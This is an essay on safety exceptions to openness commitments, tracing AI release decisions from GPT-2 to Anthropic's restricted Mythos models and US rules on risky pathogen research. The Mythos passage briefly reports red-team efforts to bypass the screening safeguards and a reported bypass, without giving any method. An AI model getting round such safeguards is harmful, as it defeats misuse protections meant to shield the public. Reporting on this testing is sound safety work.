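# How safety exceptions to openness commitments are interpreted and stretched over time

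## What a safety exception to openness is, and where it is used

Much of science and technology depends on openness commitments, which are promises or rules in favor of sharing. Universities publish their research, journals print papers that pass peer review, some AI developers release papers and software, and governments let most goods and technology leave the country without a permit. An openness commitment usually comes with a safety exception, which lawyers also call a carve-out. This is a clause or practice that allows someone to withhold something on grounds of safety or security.

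OpenAI included a very short safety exception in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. Under a promise to provide public goods, OpenAI listed "publishing most of our AI research", but in the same sentence it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Jack Clark (2018) of OpenAI attached the Charter to testimony he gave Congress that April.

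### The seven parts

Every safety exception has seven parts, though its drafters may leave several of them blank.

The *default* is what happens when nobody objects. For OpenAI in 2018, that was publishing most of its research. The *trigger* is the condition that permits withholding. OpenAI's trigger was "safety and security concerns", with no indication of how severe or well evidenced a concern had to be. The Charter was more exact about another commitment. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), and to help it instead. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger for doing so.

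The *decider* is the person or body that judges whether the exception applies. In its sentence, OpenAI attributes reduced publishing to concerns without specifying who judges them. In practice, the company itself decides whether the exception applies to its own publishing.

The next question is *what is withheld*. In 2018, "traditional publishing" meant papers and perhaps code, and it is unclear whether the phrase also covered a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) or use of the model. The answer to *from whom* is everyone outside the company, with no distinction between a university laboratory and a criminal. Other exceptions allow restricted access, in which approved users may work with the thing and the public may not. OpenAI did not say *how long* the withholding would last, and it forecast only that publishing would decrease. The Charter names nobody *who can review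 the decision*.

An earlier OpenAI mission page was firmer on two of these points. In it, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit" and expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". A formal process would at least have established who decides. The Charter includes neither commitment.

Vague drafting is reasonable in one respect, because nobody in 2018 could have listed the dangers of AI systems that did not yet exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the same trade-off in research security, where specific guidance on what counts as a vulnerability would be clearer for agencies, but fixed definitions may leave them less able to respond as threats change. The drawback of flexible wording is that people can change what an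 exception covers without changing the text.

### Openness as the default in four settings

In AI, the default of openness rests on custom and on companies' voluntary promises. At its founding, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported that day that the founders were worried about commercial interests guiding AI research, even when companies share the papers. Companies can easily withdraw such promises. The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and found that in 2018 the company dropped a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

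Openness is a stronger default in publicly funded life science, because funders as well as scientists support it. Researchers need to see one another's results to check them, and in the United States a presidential directive has protected this sharing of results since 1985, in biology and every other branch of science and engineering. The Reagan administration issued the directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which is known as NSDD-189.

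The Reagan administration issued NSDD-189 because it was worried about Soviet acquisition of American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson had concluded that significant transfer was under way, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to it. The administration also wanted to reassure scientists. In its public statement, it acknowledged widespread concern that efforts to stem the flow of sensitive technology could restrain the free exchange of basic science (Reagan Library, 1985).

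The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over findings from federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government is to use classification, the formal system of state secrets. Each agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of research they have not classified.

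This strict design requires an official either to classify the work, through a procedure with a known decider and known rules, or to leave it alone. The design allows no middle category of research that is unclassified but still restricted.

The directive does leave a little room for other restrictions, because its final sentence ends with the words "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, identified that phrase as a loophole. The cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept whatever power statutes gave them to control unclassified information, and did not mention the need to preserve openness. From the start, then, the directive allowed restrictions based on statute as well as on classification, and Congress could expand the statutory ones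 at any time.

The government has since written separate rules for the riskiest biology research. The latest, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, such as easier spread, and could seriously harm society. A funding ban acts earlier than a publication ban because it stops the experiment before there is anything to publish. For borderline projects that go ahead, researchers must propose safeguards, which can include alerting journal publishers before submitting a paper.

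Journals normally publish papers that pass peer review. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), whose signatories included the editors of Nature and of the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, added a safety exception. Under this exception, if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. The group also pointed out that scientific information spreads through seminars, meetings and electronic posting, so an editor's refusal to publish a paper does not stop its contents from spreading in other ways.

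In trade, openness means that goods and technical knowledge can leave the country without special permission. American exporters apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence for only a "relatively small percentage" of shipments, according to BIS's *License requirements and exceptions*. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* notes that even an ordinary commercial product on no control list may need a licence because of its destination, buyer or intended use. Published information, except encryption code, is not subject to these controls, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, research meant for publication is also exempt unless the researchers accept limits on publishing it.

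International law also pairs commitments to openness with exceptions. Article XI of *The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade*, the treaty at the root of the world trading system, bars member states from using licences or quotas to restrict exports, apart from some listed cases. Article XXI contains a security exception, and governments still argue about who decides when it applies. Pinchis-Paulsen's *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* describes a revived debate over how much discretion a state has to choose when and how to invoke the exception.

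| Part | AI release (OpenAI's Charter, 2018) | Federally funded life science (U.S. Government policy, 2026) | Journals (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003) | Trade (US export rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Publish most research | Fund the work and share its results | Publish what passes peer review | Export without a licence |
| Trigger | "Safety and security concerns" | Substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread, that could seriously harm society | Potential harm outweighs potential benefit | A listed item, or a sensitive destination, user or use |
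| Decider | OpenAI, by implication | Researcher and institution first, then the funding agency, with advice from a federal review body on borderline cases | The editor | BIS, with other agencies |
| What is withheld | Papers, possibly more | Federal money, and so the experiment | The paper, or part of it | Permission to ship or share |
| From whom | Everyone outside the company | Anyone who would do the work on federal funds | The journal's readers | Particular countries, firms or people |
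| How long | No end date | No end date; officials review the policy at least every four years | No end date | Until BIS grants a licence or changes the rules |
| Who can review | Nobody in the Charter | No appeal in the policy; White House offices can audit | Nobody in the statement | Other agencies; little access to courts |

The drafters wrote mostly about what triggers an exception and very little about when it ends or who reviews it. An exception with no end date and no reviewer is easy to invoke and hard to undo, because nobody has the job of checking whether the reason for it still holds. In trade, the gap is deliberate. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from the general statutes on public rule-making and on judicial review of agency decisions.

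Since 2018, OpenAI has gained a limited form of review over its releases. When it restructured, it accepted a safety and security committee on the board of its affiliated non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee's powers could include halting a product release (Claims Journal, 2026). That helps if the company reads its safety exception too narrowly and releases too much. It does little for an outside researcher who thinks OpenAI is withholding too much, because the power to stop a release would not let the committee order one.

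### Reach and drift

The reach of a safety exception is the set of things deciders actually apply it to. Drift is a change in reach over time, wider or narrower, whether or not anyone changes the written text. If reach grows too wide, deciders withhold useful and harmless work, and others can't check it. If it shrinks too far, something dangerous becomes public, and nobody can recall a published method or a downloaded model.

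The reach of a safety exception can differ between institutions even at the same time. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel gathered 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, to discuss a new federal policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science work whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants found the policy's language so open that neighbouring institutions would interpret it differently. The participants were invited, and they were the people who would have had to apply the policy, but President Trump rescinded it in 2025, so the workshop recorded how they expected to interpret the text and not how they ruled on real projects.

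The text of NSDD-189 has not changed, but the restrictions around it have grown. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) calls the directive "still-current", then lists what the government has added: wider disclosure of foreign support, limits on foreign talent programmes, and mandatory security training. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* notes that such rules generally apply to research that scientists would normally publish, which the directive was meant to keep unrestricted. A defender could fairly reply that most of these measures govern people and paperwork and leave the findings unrestricted, and that many rest on acts of Congress, which the directive's closing words allow. Both points also confirm that the restrictions have grown through the directive's loophole.

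Safety exceptions can also narrow over time, though this gets less attention. OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because it could not tell how the release would affect society. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, but warns that OpenAI may at times have to give up "some empowerment for more resilience". Legal scholars have a name only for the widening of exceptions. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, uses "national security creep" to describe the growth of security review over cross-border investment, which now lets governments intervene in more deals than ever before.

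Reach changes in six main ways:

- Officials can adopt a broader definition, as in the 2026 life-science policy, which, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains, replaced a limited list of pathogens with a test of possible consequences.
- A new decider can take over, as when an executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to designate "covered frontier models", AI systems above a classified capability threshold, an arrangement set out in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).
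- The exception can take in a new kind of object, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens that order's handling of AI systems to the controls on sensors, lasers and avionics.
- A temporary hold can become permanent: NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) traces the funding ban back to a notice of June 2025 on terminating or suspending projects.
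- Requests can replace rules, as with the pre-release review of AI models that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as "voluntary in form" but with substantial institutions behind it.
- Motives can mix, so that a company with a commercial reason to withhold also cites safety, a risk that the attorneys general of California and Delaware tried to limit at OpenAI by obliging directors to weigh only its mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026).

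Most of these examples widen reach, but the same routes can narrow it. A developer can refuse a request more easily than a rule. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary AI review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. It adds that the order's 30-day review period may be too short to reveal the risks.

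## AI developers: from a delayed release to standing restricted access

OpenAI first used the safety exception in its Charter in February 2019, less than a year after publishing the document. It decided to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since made a series of similar decisions about far more capable systems. Almost every time, they have changed what they withheld, the reasons they gave and how long they withheld it.

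### GPT-2, in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on eight million web pages. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI said it held the model back because it feared people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language in bulk, such as fake news stories, impersonation and phishing. It justified the decision by quoting the Charter's sentence about safety and security concerns, but called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It decided alone, after showing drafts of the announcement to some outside readers. It admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, and said the hold could only limit how many organisations published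 such a model early on and give people time to discuss the consequences.

Some researchers wanted the model released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the machine learning site *fast.ai*, set out the case for release because its writer thought few people had yet argued that side carefully. The writer declined to say whether OpenAI had been wrong, but argued more firmly that judging the potential for misuse takes a team from several fields who know the history of those fields.

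In February OpenAI set no date for releasing the rest of GPT-2 and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, the company revised its stance in May and began to speak of a "staged release", which means releasing an AI model in steps, to more people or in fuller form, while the developer assesses the risks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the steps as spread over a predetermined period and gives GPT-2 as an example. But OpenAI never quite fixed the period in advance. As late as August it expected to publish the largest version "in a few months", and warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller models could change that.

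OpenAI released the four sizes about three months apart: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (It at first gave the smaller three as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Before each step it weighed how easily people could get coherent text from that size, how soon others would replicate it, what misuse it could observe or infer, and how much people wanted the model for good purposes. It also gave research partners the larger versions before releasing them publicly. By August it had four partners. A group at Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, and teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting synthetic text.

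In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. The Middlebury team then adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, although the company had written in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI still published the full weights in November.

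OpenAI based its release decision partly on replication, having spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In its last weeks, the hold therefore protected very little and served mainly as a demonstration.

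The other argument concerned marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Readers in Cornell's survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI reasoned that the last increase in size added little. That is true, but the baseline was a model OpenAI itself had published three months earlier, and a developer can nearly always reach the same conclusion if it releases in small enough steps.

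### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 was much more capable, and OpenAI did not repeat the staged release of weights. In June 2020 it began selling use of the model through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a reply without holding the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The sales helped pay for its research, safety and policy work. Models this large were too expensive and difficult for most people to run. And the company could respond to misuse by changing access to the API, which it could not do with a model that people had already downloaded.

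Preventing misuse is a good reason to restrict access, and OpenAI had learned this from GPT-2. It could cut off an API customer that produced spam or harassment. It admitted customers gradually through a private beta and reviewed each proposed use before it went live, considering how open-ended it was and who would use it. Outside researchers could apply for access separately. Tens of thousands applied, and OpenAI started with what it called a very limited number.

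The hold on sign-ups lasted 17 months. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list in November 2021 and credited progress on safeguards. This fulfilled its promise to broaden access over time, but it had promised nothing about the weights, so the restriction on them had no set end. When OpenAI (2024) described this history to a US government agency that was studying open weights, it quoted the funding and misuse reasons but left out the one about size and cost, which was the most likely to stop applying because computing gets cheaper.

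When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, customers could pay to use it from the start, but the company withheld details of how it was made. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the construction of the dataset and the training method. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had published a paper on how GPT-2 worked but initially withheld the full model.

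OpenAI gave its reasons in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of models on GPT-4's scale. It didn't say there which details were dangerous and which would only have helped a rival, or whether safety alone would have justified leaving out any of them. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it didn't name them or give a date.

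In an interview reported by Kahn (2023) in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company kept details of GPT-4 secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason for limiting such information later, as models grew more capable. By his account, safety was only a minor reason for the secrecy in 2023, although OpenAI had listed it alongside competition as a present reason.

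Withholding the method also hinders safety research, because outside researchers can't tell whether a dangerous ability came from the training data without knowing what the data were. GPT-4's developers did publish a long assessment of its risks, open-source their testing software and commit to independent auditing. But Kahn quotes Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

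### New principles at OpenAI, second thoughts at Meta

OpenAI's 2018 Charter kept publishing as the default, but the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, released in April 2026 do not mention publishing research. Altman instead promises access, with the stated goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and also noted the emphasis on giving everyone access so that power does not gather in a few hands. A company can keep that promise without disclosing how its models work. Without a commitment to publish research, OpenAI would no longer need a safety exception to justify the GPT-4 omissions.

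The Charter forecast less publishing over time, whereas Altman commits the company to caution when the effects are uncertain and to "relaxing constraints with more evidence", so that restrictions start tight and loosen. He says OpenAI learned this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, from GPT-2. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough or who weighs it. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve a serious safety problem "before proceeding further", which raises the possibility that outsiders will share in the decision. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but they don't explain what became of the promise to publish.

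Meta started from a stronger commitment. Its Llama models had made it the best-known American developer of open weights, which anyone can download and run. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the benefits of very advanced AI should reach the world as broadly as possible. He added that the company would have to be rigorous about new safety risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a shift that might precede a retreat from open releases.

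As a safety exception, Zuckerberg's sentence is even less specific than OpenAI's of 2018. It names no danger, no threshold and no decision-maker except "we". The verb "choose" matters too, though this may be reading a lot into one word. A company that publishes by default has to justify holding something back, whereas one that chooses what to open has to decide on each release and needn't explain a refusal. Zuckerberg still talks about open source. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 16 uses of the phrase in a later letter of his on AI, which ran to about 6,500 words, but that count doesn't show which models the company will publish.

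### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) had reported its existence in March after a data leak. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the size of the increase in its capabilities. It still published the card and a detailed account of the model's security work.

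It was available only to organisations in a programme that Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes as a head start for defenders. The launch partners were Anthropic and eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic chose the participants, and did not announce plans for a programme to which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner" until June.

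Participants paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic offset this with up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Critics have questioned whether safety was the company's only motive for limiting access to so few participants, a dispute that depends on evidence about commercial incentives.

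The GPT-2 partners were university researchers who worked under a non-commercial agreement to find out how dangerous the model was, and OpenAI used their results to decide whether to lift the hold. Glasswing's partners, by contrast, were customers using the model for security work on their own systems. Anthropic undertook to share what it learned from them, but the programme's purpose was to fix software, and the decision about wider release did not depend on their results.

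Anthropic had said at the launch that it hoped eventually to offer Mythos-level capabilities to all its users, provided it had developed safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. It set no date. This condition is better than OpenAI's open-ended promise of February 2019 to talk again in six months, because outsiders can ask whether the company has met it. But they could not determine the answer themselves, since Anthropic would run most of the tests and judge the results. In the meantime, it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

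### One model on two sets of terms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic declared the condition met. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fortune added that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release.

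Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with separate AI systems checking requests. When one of these systems flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones in place.

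Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers would hardly notice them, but biologists would. Anthropic's own example of the model's promise was a step in designing gene therapies at which Mythos-class models beat specialised software, and the public version sends this sort of work to the weaker model. The company said it hoped to narrow the safeguards as soon as possible.

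It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to bypass them and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security staff reportedly told the White House about a bypass later that month, shortly before a US export order interrupted access to both models.

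Anthropic also blocked requests that looked like distillation, which means using a strong model's answers to train another one. It argued on safety grounds that copied abilities could spread in models without safeguards. It also described those responsible as training "competing models in authoritarian countries", and a block on distillation protects a company's product whatever the copier's intentions. As with GPT-4, though on a smaller scale, one measure serves both safety and commercial interests. Here Anthropic at least explained how the block was supposed to improve safety.

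The announcement gave exact dates only for capacity limits. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then need to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing power to restore it to their plans. For the safety restrictions, the company wrote only "soon" and "in the coming weeks".

By late 2026, restricted access had become a regular part of how Anthropic sold its models. After the export order, the company restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval, then released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 to vetted users only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two standing schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Both take applications, which is fairer than a list the company draws up itself. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of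 the April price. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, as with Fable 5.

OpenAI also restricts some cyber models to vetted users, and it limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic lists one of these cyber models, GPT-6 Cyber, among the competitors to Mythos 5.2. In its 2024 comment on open weights, OpenAI had already suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to powerful models. It compared this to security researchers' custom of keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it.

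### Whether the fears came true and the holds helped

OpenAI's judgment of GPT-2 has become firmer over the years. In November 2019 it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In 2024 it wrote that it had observed no significant misuse effects, and in 2026 Altman called the worry misplaced.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used a model they had downloaded. It could monitor GPT-3, which it kept behind an API, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse that model. OpenAI had prepared mostly for political disinformation and had not expected some of the misuse it found, including promotions for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it thought propagandists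 would want long articles, but then found in a pilot study that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking.

The 2019 forecast was more wrong about the form misuse would take than about whether it would happen. It was probably also wrong about GPT-2 in particular, which produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics. The delayed release can't be credited for the apparent lack of misuse that followed, because several groups already had their own copies and the model was probably too weak to do much damage even if OpenAI had released it in February.

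The developers' stronger arguments for restricting access are that an API lets them cut off misuse and that they can give defenders early access. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. This is a real advantage of keeping the weights private, and it doesn't depend on predictions about the future.

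The claim for Mythos Preview is that a few months of exclusive access let defenders find flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the April announcement, and InfoQ's June report put the total at 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. These figures count flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. There is also no comparison case to show how many of these flaws attackers would have found and used if Anthropic had released the model in April.

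The head-start argument also supports only a temporary hold. OpenAI predicted in 2024 that frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely, and if so, holding back a release is useful only until rivals or open models catch up. Anthropic's present restrictions rest on a different argument, that skill at breaking into systems remains dangerous in the wrong hands however many flaws defenders have already fixed. That position is reasonable, but it justifies a permanent rule, and the benefits of a short delay should not be used to defend one.

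Restricted access can also fail through leaks. The image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to start as a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, but its weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Anthropic's partners use Mythos through an API or a cloud provider and never receive the weights, which makes a similar leak less likely as more partners gain access.

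### Shorter waits, and no end

| Decision | What the company withheld | Reasons it gave | Who had access meanwhile | How the hold ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full weights, training data and code | Misuse | Research partners | Full weights published after nine months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Weights, and at first open sign-up | Funding, cost of running the model, misuse | Approved customers and a few researchers | Waiting list ended after 17 months; no end set for the weights |
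| GPT-4, 2023 | Size, hardware, data and training method | Competition and safety | Unnamed third parties, as planned | No date set |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model | Capabilities open to misuse | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Public version with safeguards after two months |
| Mythos 5 to 5.2, from June 2026 | Full cybersecurity and biology abilities | Misuse | Vetted organisations | No date set |

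The exception has narrowed from a whole model to a few subjects, but within those subjects the hold has become indefinite. The public waited nine months for the full GPT-2 and received all of its abilities in November 2019. It waited only about two months for a version of Mythos, but the most sensitive abilities of Mythos-class models have been off limits to the public since April 2026, with no release date.

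The two changes may be connected. Withholding GPT-2 annoyed every researcher who wanted the model and gave them all reason to press OpenAI for an end date. A restriction that affects fewer than one session in twenty leaves most customers content, and those with the strongest complaint can apply for an exemption. The people still shut out, such as independent researchers with no organisation to vouch for them, are few and have little influence. A precise restriction does less harm than a crude one, so it also faces less pressure to end.

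The number of reasons given has not grown steadily. OpenAI gave one in 2019, three in 2020 and two in 2023, while Anthropic returned to roughly one in April 2026 and added distillation in June. Who makes the decision has changed more. OpenAI made the GPT-2 decision alone, whereas Anthropic now describes expanding access to Mythos "in consultation with the US government". The exception also no longer depends on alarm about a particular model. Security teams apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for advanced capabilities on several current models, including some outside the Mythos line, and on "future models".

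## Research oversight policy: from a list of pathogens to an open-ended risk test

AI developers have mostly decided case by case which abilities are too dangerous to release, whereas the US government has tried to set the rules for biology in advance. Since 2012 it has issued six texts defining which federally funded experiments need special oversight, and the definition has grown from 15 named agents to almost any microbe that can do harm. Officials reused much of the wording each time, so the changes can be traced from one text to the next.

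### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set three tests that a project had to meet to count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian influenza. It also had to produce, aim to produce or be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Finally, officials had to judge that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

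The last test required judgment, but the list and the seven effects had already excluded nearly all biology research, so a strict or lenient official could change the outcome for only a few projects. The consequences of being covered were also fairly mild. The agency and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which could specify where and how to publish. If that was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work under NSDD-189, or withhold funding.

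In 2014 the government gave universities and other funded institutions their own duties under the same scope. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) summarises a public consultation in which the office asked whether to extend the rules to all microbes or all life sciences. Of the 18 comments on that question, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured expansion. One commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research with one of the seven effects. The office kept the list because this kind of oversight would be new to many institutions, and it exempted weakened forms of the 15 agents. Twelve years later the government adopted a policy very close to that commenter's proposal.

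### Pandemic potential without a list

The 2012 list included no coronavirus. In 2017, officials wrote a separate definition for pandemic risk, as a condition for ending a pause in funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

The US Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen by its traits and named no specific pathogens. To qualify, a pathogen had to be likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible, with wide and uncontrollable spread in people. The guidance recommended that agencies review projects expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogens, meaning those produced by increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Natural strains did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. The guidance was not binding,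 but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own framework with a similar scope.

Of the six texts, the 2017 guidance also has the clearest provision for narrowing its scope. If new information about risks or benefits made review unnecessary for a pathogen, the White House science office and the funding agency could jointly release it from review after consulting other departments. The funding agency was then supposed to tell the public.

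COVID-19 exposed a weakness in requiring high virulence. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, a policy article published in Science in December 2022, pointed out that the disease killed less than 1% of those infected, compared with an average of over 50% of known cases for the Sudan strain of Ebola. COVID-19 still caused enormous loss of life because it spread easily. The article called for a wider definition.

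The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened the scope of oversight and merged the earlier policies into two categories. Category 2 covered pandemic risk, and a pathogen now needed only to be likely to spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality". Category 1 replaced the 15 agents with every agent on the government's existing register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups and most of those in the second highest. It also covered unclassified agents that need a high-containment laboratory. The number of listed effects rose from seven to nine.

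In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) described the change as replacing a short list with broad categories. They quoted Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who called it "a big and important step forward". The new system still relied largely on lists, most of which other officials maintained for other purposes. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

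The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it, so nobody found out how well it would work.

### Executive Order 14292

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write a policy that would "clearly define the scope of covered research", but they took more than 14 months. In the meantime, agencies had to use the order's own definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" to decide which funding to suspend.

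That definition went back to the seven effects of 2012 but replaced the 15 agents with a condition that the work "could result in significant societal consequences", a phrase the order did not define. The order also made smaller changes to the 2012 wording. The 2012 policy had covered work that disrupts immunity only if it lacked "clinical or agricultural justification". The order omitted those words, but it narrowed the effect concerning more susceptible hosts to human hosts. Its opening sentence was narrower still, because it described research that enhances an agent's "pathogenicity" or increases its transmissibility, and some of the seven effects, such as helping an agent evade detection, need not do either.

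In the week of the order, experts warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefit, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of the order but said the order threatened research essential to pandemic preparedness.

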